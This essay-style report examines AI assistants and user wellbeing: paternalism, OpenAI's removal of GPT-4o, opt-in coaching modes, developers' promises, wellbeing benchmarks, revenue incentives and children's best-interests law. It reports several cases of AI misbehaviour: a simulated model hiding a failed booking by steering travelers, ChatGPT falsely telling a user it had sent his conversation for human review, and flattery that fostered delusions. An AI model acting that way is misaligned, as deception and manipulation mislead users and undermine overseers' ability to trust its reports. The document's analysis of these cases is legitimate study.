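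Steering users is milder than restricting them. During long sessions, ChatGPT asks whether this is a good time for a break, and users can dismiss the message with one click. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call such designs nudges, because they influence people without forbidding any option or making it much harder to choose. Dworkin doubts that a reminder or a warning label interferes with anyone's liberty. Some nudges are more troubling because they rely on people's tendency to leave things as they are. Automatic pension enrollment, for example, relies on few employees bothering to opt out. Telling people about a default may not weaken it. In a study of end-of-life care, a default worked just as well on people who knew it had been chosen for the effect defaults usually have.

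Withholding an answer is the hardest case to judge. OpenAI decided in August 2025 that ChatGPT shouldn't answer a question like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" and should help the user think it through instead. If the user has described only her side of an ordinary quarrel, ChatGPT has no reliable answer to withhold. But if she has described being hit, withholding a well-founded warning so that she can reach her own decision is much closer to a doctor hiding a diagnosis.

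### The argument for serving people's choices

The usual objection to optimizing for wellbeing runs as follows:

1. Adults judge their own good better than a company does.
2. A company that optimizes for their wellbeing acts on its judgment instead of theirs.
3. So the company should give them what they choose.

The first premise is mostly true. A viewer who has been watching for two hours knows whether they have an exam in the morning, and the company doesn't. The company also earns more from some conclusions about what is good for the viewer than from others. It may know things the viewer can't, such as how thousands of similar people felt after six months with a new feed, but it could share that information and let the viewer decide.

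The premise is weaker when the product has shaped the person's judgment. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, a model hid a failed booking by talking users out of their trips. A real traveler might come away satisfied, and a company could then mistake its model's influence for the traveler's own judgment. John Stuart Mill thought it permissible to stop someone from stepping onto a damaged bridge if there was no other way to warn them. Soft paternalists accept this sort of interference only to check that a person is acting knowingly and voluntarily, and then they respect the choice. By that standard, a company should tell the traveler that the booking failed and let the traveler decide whether the trip is a good idea.

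Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found that people would pay for limits on their own app use. The participants also predicted their own use well, so they seem to have known what was good for them and then done something else. This counts against the argument's conclusion rather than its first premise, because respecting people's judgment may sometimes mean not serving their next impulse. A pension plan called Save More Tomorrow applies the same idea by having employees commit now to saving part of their future raises.

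The second premise is true of switching models in secret and false of a limit that the user has set. In cases between these, a company can claim to be serving users' own goals. According to Geekflare's *Sam Altman Talks About AI as ‘Life Coach’*, Sam Altman wrote that treating adults like adults will sometimes include pushing back, to make sure they get what they really want. Dworkin calls interference weak paternalism when it corrects only the means people use to reach their goals. Forcing someone to wear a seatbelt is weak paternalism if they care more about safety than convenience, but strong paternalism if they really prefer convenience. A company that turns off autoplay at eleven is assuming that its viewers value sleep more than watching another video, and it could check this by asking them.

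Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would be too strong. Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, argues that Mill's appeal to good results can establish only a presumption against interfering. A critic could instead use the argument, described by Arneson (1998) in *Paternalism*, that paternalism violates people's right of autonomy whatever its consequences. Then it doesn't matter who judges better, because people are entitled to make their own mistakes. But a right to choose among products doesn't obviously oblige a company to keep supplying one of them forever.

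### The removal of GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and began removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Users protested, and on August 8 Altman said the model would return for Plus subscribers (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). By August 12 all paying users had it back, and Altman promised plenty of notice if OpenAI ever retired it. OpenAI gave 15 days' notice on January 29, 2026, and removed the model from ChatGPT on February 13.

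OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o in August was only partly paternalistic. One aim of GPT-5 was to spare people a confusing menu of models, but OpenAI also presented less emotional reliance as an improvement over GPT-4o. Many users objected to having the decision made for them. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts from the first nine days, one of which compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" taking away a plate of food. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described relying on it for things like creative work. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were almost twice as likely as the others to mention rights (28% against 15%), but not significantly more likely to express grief. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are better evidence of why people protested than of what ChatGPT's users in general thought.

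OpenAI (2026) explained the final retirement by saying that its newer models had better personalities and more style settings, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates demand because only paying users could choose the model, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it.

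OpenAI's announcement left out another reason for the decision. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, cites people briefed on the decision who said officials had found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move users to safer models. A judge had recently consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and a killing involving ChatGPT users, so OpenAI also had its own interests to protect.

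The same report describes a man in Arizona who says that GPT-4o talked him out of a suicide attempt and inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents. It also cites a victims' group that has collected 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o. Both outcomes probably happened, but these accounts don't show how common either was.

Removing the model did some harm too. Julian De Freitas and colleagues classified 54,861 Reddit posts from before and after two updates that changed a chatbot's personality. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that the share of negative posts on the ChatGPT forum rose from 20% to 33% after the switch to GPT-5. About 15% of the ChatGPT posts that expressed a loss of attachment also mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope". De Freitas says that attachment to an AI isn't a problem in itself, but it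 leaves people vulnerable to what the company does next.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports the argument that the protest was evidence against the model, because GPT-4o had become so good at catering to people that they resisted its retirement. This could be true of some protesters, but people would also protest the loss of something that was good for them. The argument needs evidence from outside the protest, such as whether people were glad a year later that the model had gone. Some clearly weren't glad by October 2026, when *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reported that campaigners were asking OpenAI to release the trained model so that others could run it.

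### What each theory would have advised

A desire theorist who counts every actual desire would have kept GPT-4o for the people who strongly wanted it. But Parfit's addict also strongly wants the next dose, so a theorist who counts only global preferences would ask whether users wanted a life in which they confided in GPT-4o. Many evidently did. Wu found that among posts up to March 2026 that gave a reason for keeping the model, the most common reason was trust and a continuing relationship (37%). An informed-desire theorist would also ask whether these users would feel the same once they understood how readily the model praised everyone.

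A hedonist would have weighed the comfort against the grief of losing it and the misery of users the model led into delusion. An objective-list theorist would have given GPT-4o a lot of credit for the Arizona man, since he has his parents back, and very little for someone who stopped seeing friends. If the question is life satisfaction, the Arizona man's own judgment of his life counts heavily.

All of them except the theorist who counts every desire would have had to treat different users differently, and OpenAI could do that only by judging from people's conversations who was at risk. They could have agreed much more easily on how to withdraw the model. A sudden removal causes grief, frustrates people's plans and disrupts work. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) suggests gradual transitions and a period when the old and new models are both available. However, a gradual transition means that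 anyone the model is harming goes on using it for longer.

### An opt-in wellbeing mode

In their position paper, Anderson and colleagues try to avoid paternalism through consent. They want each provider to offer at least one widely accessible mode that it trains and evaluates for users' long-term wellbeing. Users would turn this mode on themselves and pick the assistant's role. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and a coach challenges them when it matters. When the assistant pushes back, it should briefly explain why, citing the user's stated goals or the evidence, and the user can overrule it, change the goal or switch roles.

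Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but repeated over weeks it can delay an honest look at the situation. A coach would point out the repetition and perhaps ask whether the user would rather find out. It would suggest stronger steps, such as outside help, only if things got worse. The provider would follow up with volunteers days or weeks later to judge whether this works, rerun its tests after each major update, and disclose what each mode is optimized for.

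Dworkin counts interference as paternalistic only if it happens without consent, and in this mode the user asks for the pushback. A blunt coach is then no more paternalistic than a personal trainer. Anderson and colleagues admit that some steering would remain, since a company still writes the labels and chooses the default, and they want auditors to check these choices.

A more serious objection is that the people who most need the mode may not turn it on. Take the earlier example of a million users, 1,500 of them emotionally reliant. If they turned the mode on as rarely as Instagram users chose to hide like counts (0.72%), it would reach about 11 of them. If it were on by default and 35% left it on, as Instagram users did when like counts were hidden by default, it would reach about 525. The real figures could be quite different, but someone who trusts a flattering assistant has little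 reason to look for a harsher one. Willison notes that before GPT-5 many ChatGPT users stayed with GPT-4o simply because it was the default, and missed better models in the menu.

Anderson and colleagues would leave the ordinary default in place, because unrequested pushback could seem intrusive. A company could instead make everyone choose a role the first time they ask for personal advice. That would reach people who never open the settings and still leave the decision to them.

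People may also not stick to the mode they choose. Someone who picks the coach on Sunday can switch to the concierge at one in the morning on Wednesday, just when the coach would have been useful. The right to overrule the mode makes it acceptable but also easy to escape. The limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment worked partly because most people couldn't lift them immediately.

One compromise would be to let users reject any piece of advice immediately but delay a change of role until the next day. This overrides what the user wants on Wednesday, though with permission they gave on Sunday. That seems reasonable for a one-day delay. A lock of several months would be much harder to defend, because the user may genuinely change their mind in that time.

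### Letting users choose the measure

OpenAI's newer models let people adjust the assistant's warmth and enthusiasm, but not what OpenAI counts as success. A company could go further and let users choose the measure of success. It could let them set the weight on predicted ratings with a slider. In the earlier example of two videos, anyone who set the weight above 4.4 would see the shorter, better-rated one first. One viewer might ask the app to go by the ratings they give the next morning, and another by how much Spanish they learned.

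This fits Haybron and Tiberius's idea of promoting what the people affected see as good for them, and it largely answers the second premise of the paternalism argument. But the company would still have to predict each measure from sparse answers, and it can't run an A/B test on one person to find out whether their Spanish is improving because of the app. Most people would probably never move the slider, so the company's default would still determine what they see.

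Some users would also choose badly. Someone with anorexia might ask a chatbot to measure its success by how much weight they lose, and a company that optimized for that measure would help them starve. Soft paternalism gives a reason to refuse, since the illness may be distorting the choice, but the company then has to decide which other goals come from distorted judgment. It could refuse only those that threaten severe harm and publish a list of them so that users know in advance.

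## What AI developers have promised and what can be checked

A published list of goals a company refuses to pursue would help users only if they could tell whether the company kept to it. The same is true of developers' other promises about wellbeing. These include values, such as caring about the user; design rules, such as reminders to take a break; tests that a new model has to pass; and limits on how the company makes money. It is hard to show that a company has broken a promise to hold a value, because almost any behavior is compatible with one. A limit on how the company makes money can be quite precise, but most of the evidence about it is in the company's own records.

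### OpenAI

In August 2025 OpenAI said it cared less about time spent than about whether people leave ChatGPT having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also counts return visits as a good sign, but the two measures can conflict. Suppose someone gets help preparing for a hard conversation with their boss, has the conversation, and doesn't open ChatGPT again for a month. Someone else gets useless advice and also stays away for a month, so their return visits look the same. OpenAI could tell them apart by asking whether they got what they came for, but its post doesn't report how often users say they did.

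At the end of the post, OpenAI says its one test is whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support. This is a value rather than a test, since the company itself decides whether it feels reassured.

The break reminders that OpenAI introduced the same day are a design rule, and anyone who chats for long enough can check that they appear. In the version OpenAI showed, the two buttons read "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", so neither clearly ends the session. OpenAI could test whether the reminders work by comparing people who see them with a randomly chosen group who don't, but outsiders can't run that test.

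OpenAI made the promise closest to a real test in October 2025, when it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations, automated graders scored the updated GPT-5 model at 97% compliance with OpenAI's policy, against 50% for the August version. Clinicians who rated a smaller set of replies found 42% fewer bad ones from the updated model than from GPT-4o. The two comparisons use different older models, so the results need not match, but the gap suggests that the clinicians may have been stricter than the automated graders.

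The post doesn't name a score that would stop a release, so the test is monitored but is not yet a guardrail. The main score is also rather narrow. According to OpenAI's addendum to the GPT-5 system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, it measures only whether a reply contains something OpenAI's policy disallows, so a useless but harmless reply would pass. In a later report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it built harder tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, because the older tests had become too easy. That is sensible, but it makes it difficult for outsiders to follow one score over several years.

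### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In October 2026 the company reorganized it around faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that as models take on more consequential work, they need to understand people's intentions and values, because instructions won't cover every situation.

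*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarizes care, the value that sounds closest to wellbeing, as attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing work that people can rely on. A good accountant does all of this without having a view on whether the client's life is going well.

A passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) addresses the longer term more directly. It says the model should consider how users might respond to information they lack or to a chance to reconsider. For example, the model can point out that someone might regret sending an angry email. But it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. This is close to an informed-desire theory of wellbeing, with a rule against acting on those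 predicted desires without asking the user.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the new version is similar to the old one, which he considered solid. He objects that OpenAI removed the sections headed "love humanity" and "be curious" as if they were matters of style. He also finds many of the new examples too easy, because several principles already lead to the same answer. This makes the document harder to check, because if the examples never show what to do when respect for a choice conflicts with concern for the person, a tester can't say which answer would break the rule.

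OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) argues that detailed public rules let people tell whether a behavior is a mistake or intended, and that nobody could debate the boundaries of a bare instruction to be "helpful and safe". The October version of the Model Spec goes well beyond such an instruction. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of its rules remain as defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits where people need protection.

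In March OpenAI also released a set of test scenarios covering as much of the Model Spec as possible, along with its models' scores by section. These tests make promises about behavior within one conversation the easiest to check. But a single bad answer proves little, because OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the spec, which it usually writes up to three months ahead of what they can do.

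In the March post, OpenAI also says it intends to optimize responses for user benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This is one of the promises most relevant to wellbeing, but OpenAI still decides which time is beneficial. The flattering GPT-4o update might well have satisfied this commitment, since OpenAI could say it was training on what users liked. To check the commitment, an outsider would need to see the reward signals used in training and the measures that OpenAI uses to decide launches, but it publishes little about either.

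### Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta

Anthropic's constitution describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and to accept the kinds of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but perhaps not if they have said they want to become a better programmer.

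Mowshowitz contrasts this emphasis on character with the Model Spec's rules of action. A model with good character may do better in situations that no rule anticipated, but a broken rule is easier to identify. The best evidence on reliance would come from asking Claude's regular users, after months of use, whether they endorse how they have come to use it. Anthropic's published tests cover areas such as sycophancy and replies to people in crisis, and a model can do well on these while users come to rely on it in ways they wouldn't endorse.

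In August 2026, Axios' *Study* (2026) carried brief statements from several developers about research on how chatbots respond to suicide risk. Anthropic cited training informed by experts and classifiers meant to detect signs of crisis. Google said it was committed to ensuring that Gemini plays a positive role in people's wellbeing. Google's statement expresses a value, and it would be hard to name a result that showed Google had failed to uphold it.

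Microsoft's promises in this period mostly concern control of its models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company's 37-page draft code is meant to guide the models it develops from 2027. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the code covers the company's in-house models and bars them from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. Testers could try to catch a model breaking either rule, but a model that follows both could still routinely flatter its users.

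A team at Meta chose the training signal for its Love reactions experiment partly because the signal was linked to retention. That detail is more informative than a general statement would be.

| Promise | Kind | What would show it broken | Can outsiders see this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI doesn't measure success by time spent | Value | Team goals or launches that reward longer sessions | Mostly through leaks and lawsuits |
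| ChatGPT suggests breaks | Design rule | Long sessions with no reminder | Yes, by using it |
| OpenAI tests new models for emotional reliance | Test with no stated pass mark | A release without the test | Partly, if OpenAI publishes the scores |
| OpenAI optimizes answers for user benefit, not revenue | Business constraint | Revenue or minutes among the training rewards | No |
| Claude weighs users' long-term flourishing | Value | Regular users who regret how they rely on it | Only if someone surveys them |
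| Gemini plays a positive role in wellbeing | Value | Hard to specify | No |
| Microsoft's models don't resist shutdown | Design rule, in draft | A model that resists in a test | Not before the rule takes effect |

### Outside tests

Building Humane Technology, a Silicon Valley collective, made HumaneBench to measure whether assistants protect users' wellbeing. Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being* describes 800 prompts on subjects such as body image, unhealthy attachment and relationship stress. The team tested 15 models on these prompts under ordinary conditions, with an instruction to prioritize wellbeing, and with an instruction to disregard it.

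Most models behaved acceptably under ordinary conditions, and every model scored higher when told to prioritize wellbeing. This suggests developers could improve on the default behavior, although the instruction may also have revealed what the graders wanted. When told to disregard wellbeing, 10 of the 15 became harmful, according to ForkLog. GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did not. TechCrunch's *A new AI benchmark tests whether chatbots protect human well-being* reports that GPT-5 had the best score for prioritizing long-term wellbeing, 0.99, while Grok 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash shared the lowest score for respecting attention and being honest, −0.94. Developers have since replaced these late-2025 models, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

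The hostile condition seems a fair test for cases where someone other than the user instructs the model, as often happens. A companion app, for example, can add hidden text that tells the model to keep people talking, and a model that follows that instruction gives those users little protection. A developer could reasonably object that models are supposed to follow instructions within limits. In OpenAI's own example, a user who asks for insults as a joke should generally get them, but there the user is the one giving the instruction.

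ImpactBench, from the MIT Media Lab, tests AI assistants on whole conversations. One AI model plays a user, the assistant answers over several turns, and another model judges the transcript against criteria written by experts. Scores run from −1 (the AI consistently harms some part of wellbeing) to +1 (it consistently benefits it). MIT Media Lab's *Whether AI supports mental health or encourages harm?* stresses that researchers, not the developers, run the tests and that readers can trace every score to its transcripts. This is an advantage over scores that companies publish about themselves. But because the users are simulated, the scores rate the assistant's replies and don't measure changes in anyone's wellbeing. A score of zero, described as no net effect on wellbeing, means that good and bad replies balanced out.

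The Flourishing AI Benchmark, which the technology company Gloo published in 2025, fits an objective-list theory of wellbeing because its 1,229 questions cover seven areas, including relationships, finances, character and faith. It combines the seven scores with a geometric mean, so a weak area lowers the overall score more than it would with an ordinary average. A model with 90 in six areas and 20 in the seventh would average 80 but get a geometric mean of about 73. The best of the 28 models in the first round scored 72 out of 100, with faith among the weaker areas. Religious users may care much more about that weakness than secular users.

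### What a script can't show about months of use

Even an assistant with an excellent test score may reply badly at some point over months of use. Suppose someone sends 30 messages a day for six months, or 5,400 in all, and 1% of them raise the kind of issue that a reliance test covers. If the assistant has a 97% chance of handling each of these 54 messages well, and its failures are independent, the chance of at least one bad reply is about 81%. One bad reply may do no harm. But failures probably aren't independent, because an assistant that remembers past conversations can carry a mistake into the next one.

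Allan Brooks, a ChatGPT user, spent nearly a month in 2025 in a conversation that convinced him the fate of the world depended on him. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler (2025) analyzed the transcripts, which run to more than a million words. He reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in them, so the problem was detectable. When Brooks realized what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report it, the chatbot claimed to have sent the conversation for human review, which it cannot do. Testing the model alone would not reveal the failure of OpenAI's support team, which answered Brooks's later message with advice on changing the name ChatGPT called him.

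OpenAI has since worked on its models' reliability in long conversations. In October 2025, it estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations involving suicide and self-harm.

People also disagree about whether a single reply is good. OpenAI published an example of a good reply to a user who says they prefer talking to AI over real people. The assistant says it wants to add to the good things people offer, not replace them, and ends by asking what makes these conversations feel easier. Platformer objected that the question keeps the user chatting and invites a compliment. But a therapist might well ask the same question, since the answer could show what the person finds hard about other people. Which reading is right depends on whether the user then calls a friend, which a transcript doesn't show.

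An assistant could pass every benchmark and never give a bad reply, yet still make people slightly lonelier, as the trial of two weeks without AI suggests. OpenAI and its MIT collaborators also found that effects vary with people's circumstances and how they choose to use the model, both of which a scripted test has to set in advance.

amandango, in *AI Wellbeing Dashboard*, proposes asking people how AI products affect them and ranking the products publicly by the answers. This would at least involve real users. But people devoted to a companion app would probably rate it highly, and those who had quit might not answer. Developers are better placed to follow users over time. In *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, OpenAI staff promised to expand their research on emotional impact and to share openly what they learn. The company has since published prevalence estimates and test scores,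 which partly keeps the promise, but not the error rates needed to interpret the estimates.

### Who pays

OpenAI argues that its goals match its users' goals because people who find ChatGPT helpful will subscribe for the long term. The argument has some merit, because under a flat monthly fee, extra chatting costs the company money. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and each message costs the company one cent. Someone who sends 500 messages leaves a profit of $15, and someone who sends 1,000 leaves $10. An app funded by advertising doesn't have this incentive to limit use.

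But the company also wants subscribers to renew. If the lighter user has a 90% chance of renewing each month, they stay for 10 months on average and bring in $150. If heavier use becomes a habit that raises the chance to 95%, the heavier user stays for 20 months and brings in $200. The company therefore earns more from whatever makes people unwilling to cancel, which could be usefulness or attachment. OpenAI's decision to bring back GPT-4o for paying users after the protests fits this, though its later decision to retire the model counts somewhat in the company's favor.

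Advertising can make longer conversations more profitable. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) reports that Sam Altman called combining ads with AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the United States on its free plan and its $8-a-month plan. It had reportedly projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of the year. If ads bring in an average of two cents a message and each message costs the company one cent, every extra message earns a cent of profit, so an hour of idle chat is more profitable than a quick answer.

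OpenAI's case for ads is that it needs to make money from free users and wants the technology in as many hands as possible, according to a representative quoted by WAN-IFRA (2026). Ads may leave poorer users better off if the alternative is a much worse free product. OpenAI also said it would label ads, keep them separate from answers, and keep them away from sensitive topics such as mental health.

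Outsiders can check most of those limits with test accounts. They could also ask the same questions many times on plans with and without ads and compare the answers. Neither method would show whether a team had started favoring versions of ChatGPT that lead to longer sessions, the change critics have most reason to fear.

OpenAI also sells access to its models to other developers, who usually pay by the amount of text processed, so OpenAI earns more when an app's users chat more. Because of this expense, a developer who charges users a flat fee has some reason to keep chats short, while one who sells ads or extra messages doesn't.

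An independent auditor could review team goals, training rewards and launch decisions without publishing them. In June 2026, OpenAI backed independent audits of safeguards for young people (OpenAI, 2026). If such audits also covered adults and the promise about revenue and time on site, an outsider could check the commitment that is now hardest to verify.

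## The best interests of the child as a legal standard

Auditors need a standard for judging safeguards for young people, and the best interests of the child has the widest legal backing. It comes from the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, a 1989 treaty that every UN member state except the United States has ratified. CRIN's *Article 3* reproduces the treaty's requirement that the child's best interests "shall be a primary consideration" in all actions concerning children. The treaty binds governments, so companies have to meet the standard only where a country writes it into its own law.

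The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, a body of experts, interprets the treaty in documents called general comments. Its *General comment No. 14* (2013) gives the standard three roles. It is a right, which entitles children to have their interests assessed and treated as a primary consideration when interests compete. It is a principle of interpretation, so when a law can be read in more than one way, officials should choose the reading that serves the child better. It is also a rule of procedure, under which decision-makers must examine the likely effects on children and explain how they weighed them. The right covers unidentified children and children in general, so it can apply to a product's young users even if the product team never meets them.

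In General Comment 25 (2021), the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child applied the best-interests standard to the design and management of digital services. The committee asked governments to consider all of children's rights, including their rights to information, protection and a say in the decision. According to BICE (2021), a Catholic children's charity, the committee consulted 709 children, who asked for control of suspicious messages, data collection and people with bad intentions online.

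### How it differs from a wellbeing score

Suppose a chatbot company tests a feature that sends parents every conversation their teenager has. Average wellbeing rises by 0.03 SD, because a few parents learn of a serious problem early and step in. A team with wellbeing as its target would launch the feature. Someone assessing the best interests of the child would also consider the lost privacy of every other teenager, including one who is asking the chatbot whether they might be gay, and would then ask whether a narrower alert could bring most of the benefit. Because the assessment has no common unit for privacy and safety, the company can't decide by maximizing a score and has to give reasons for its choice.

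The treaty also leaves room for other people's interests because it makes the child's interests "a primary consideration" rather than "the primary consideration". A company may therefore consider its costs and its adult users. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child reserves the stronger phrase "the paramount consideration" for certain cases, such as adoption. *Best interests of the child in the digital environment* (2024), from the campaign group 5Rights Foundation, favors putting children's rights ahead of commercial interests in digital products.

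A score can embarrass the company that chose it, which is one advantage over an assessment of the child's best interests. An assessment can easily reach the conclusion the company wanted, and two companies can assess the same feature and disagree. UNICEF's *Best Interests of the Child in Relation to the Digital Environment* notes that no unified framework ensures that decisions give the standard its due place.

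### From the treaty to product rules

Britain was the first country to turn the best-interests standard into design rules. Its data protection regulator has applied the Children's Code since September 2021 to online services that children are likely to use. Under the first of the code's 15 standards, companies should treat the child's best interests as a primary consideration when they design a service. The regulator considers the code when deciding whether a company has broken data protection law, though the code isn't itself a law.

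In the months before the code took effect, YouTube turned off autoplay by default for under-18s, Instagram made new accounts for under-16s private by default, and TikTok stopped sending notifications to its youngest teenagers after 9 p.m. The companies were also under pressure from the US Congress, so the code may not fully explain these changes. Fines are weaker evidence of the code's effect. The British regulator fined TikTok £12.7 million in 2023 for letting under-13s use the app without parental consent before the code applied. Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €345 million the same year under general EU data protection law, partly for making children's accounts public by default.

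The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms open to minors to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission recommended turning off autoplay and streaks by default, and ranking posts more by what minors say they want than by what they click. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform complies. In February 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the Act.

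| Rule | How a company complies | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UK Children's Code | Assesses children's best interests and follows 14 further standards | Applied since September 2021 |
| EU guidelines on minors | Reviews risks and adopts recommended defaults | Not binding, published July 2025 |
| California Age-Appropriate Design Code | Follows privacy rules, some of which refer to best interests | Partly blocked by courts, March 2026 |
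| California SB 976 | Gets a parent's consent before giving a minor a personalized feed | Judge refused twice to block it, August 2026 |
| California SB 243 | Follows fixed rules for companion chatbots | In effect since January 2026 |

SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. These rules are easy to check, but a chatbot could follow all of them and still encourage a lonely child to prefer it to other children.

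### The California code in court

California's legislature unanimously passed the Age-Appropriate Design Code in 2022, borrowing heavily from Britain's. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, sued before the law took effect. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, blocked the requirement that companies write impact assessments. The assessments had to cover matters such as autoplay and harmful content, and the court held that making companies report on these matters regulates what they say.

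In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), decided in March, the Ninth Circuit found a clause that relied on children's "best interests" too vague to enforce. The clause let a company keep more of a child's data than its service needed only if the company could show a compelling reason that this was in "the best interests of children". California argued that judges use the same standard in custody cases. The court replied that a custody judge examines one child's circumstances, whereas a company would have to decide in advance for every child who might use its product.

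Another clause banned companies from using a child's data in ways they had reason to know were "materially detrimental" to a child's wellbeing. California gave examples such as using data to recommend gambling. The judges found sleep loss, distraction and hurt feelings much harder to classify, and objected that harm to a single child could be enough to break the law. If a notification harms one child in 100,000, the chance that it harms none of a million child users is about 1 in 22,000. Almost any feature of a popular app would therefore risk a penalty of up to $2,500 per affected child, or $7,500 if the violation was intentional.

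That is a good argument against attaching fines to such broad words, but it is less convincing as an argument against the standard, because the UN committee applies it to children in general. The committee asks for an assessment with reasons, whereas California's blocked clauses penalized companies for reaching the wrong answer. At least in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers, American lawmakers may violate free speech if they require the assessment, and a ban on whatever fails it may be too vague. Marmor (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act*, points out that other states' design codes use the same terms.

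Much of the law survived. Loeb & Loeb's *Ninth Circuit Rules Parts of California Age-Appropriate Design Code Are Effective* (2026) describes many provisions as now enforceable, including a duty to either estimate users' ages or give everyone the privacy protections meant for children. Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) emphasizes that several of the most consequential provisions remain blocked while the case goes back to the lower court.

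### Assessing a chatbot's memory

Suppose a company is doing an impact assessment of a chatbot that keeps notes on what users tell it. Over a school term, a 14-year-old has mentioned that fractions confuse her, that she is fighting with her mother, and that she skips lunch. The company has to decide what the chatbot should remember by default.

1. **Describe the feature.** The team writes down what the chatbot stores, for how long, who can see it, and whether the company also uses it for advertising or training.
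2. **Ask the people affected.** Designers may be thinking about hackers, while teenagers may worry more about a brother opening the app on the family tablet.
3. **List the interests.** Memory helps her learn, and may reveal a pattern of skipped meals that no single conversation would. It also reduces her privacy and makes the chatbot feel more like a friend.
4. **Compare designs.** The team looks for one that keeps most of the benefits and does less harm.
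5. **Decide, and record the reasons.** The company's own interest in return visits counts here, but it comes after hers.
6. **Check the result.** The team looks at what happened and changes the design if it was wrong.

| Design | Learning | Privacy | Noticing a pattern of harm | Pull toward the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remember everything | Good | Poor | Possible | Strong |
| Remember nothing | Loses track of fractions | Good | Unlikely | Weaker |
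| Remember schoolwork only | Good | Good | Unlikely | Weaker |
| Schoolwork, plus a safety record that expires after 30 days | Good | Fair | Possible | Weaker |

The last design seems the best default. The chatbot would use the safety record only to decide when to suggest help or alert someone, and would tell her that the record exists. She could turn on wider memory herself, and a 17-year-old might reasonably get it with fewer restrictions.

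Suppose she then writes, "forget what I said about lunch, I was joking." Under this design, the chatbot deletes its ordinary notes, keeps the safety record until it expires, and tells her so. She may confide less afterward, which is a drawback. If most teenagers stop mentioning problems once they know about the record, it will protect fewer of them than the team hoped, and the company should reconsider at step six. Another careful team might choose seven days instead of 30, but the written reasons would at least let an outsider see what the two teams disagreed about.

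### ChatGPT for Teens

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), it switches on when users give an age in that range or when OpenAI's software estimates they are under 18. Its Study Mode guides students through problems instead of solving them, and reminders encourage breaks. Parents who link their account can set Study Hours, when new chats start in Study Mode, and Quiet Hours, when the teenager can't use the app. They can also receive alerts about serious risks, now including eating disorders. OpenAI's rules for these users bar ChatGPT from using romantic language, encouraging emotional dependence or implying that it has feelings.

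Common Sense Media, a US group that advises families about media, had supported the idea of a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Its research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, also warned in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them. On October 7 it rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

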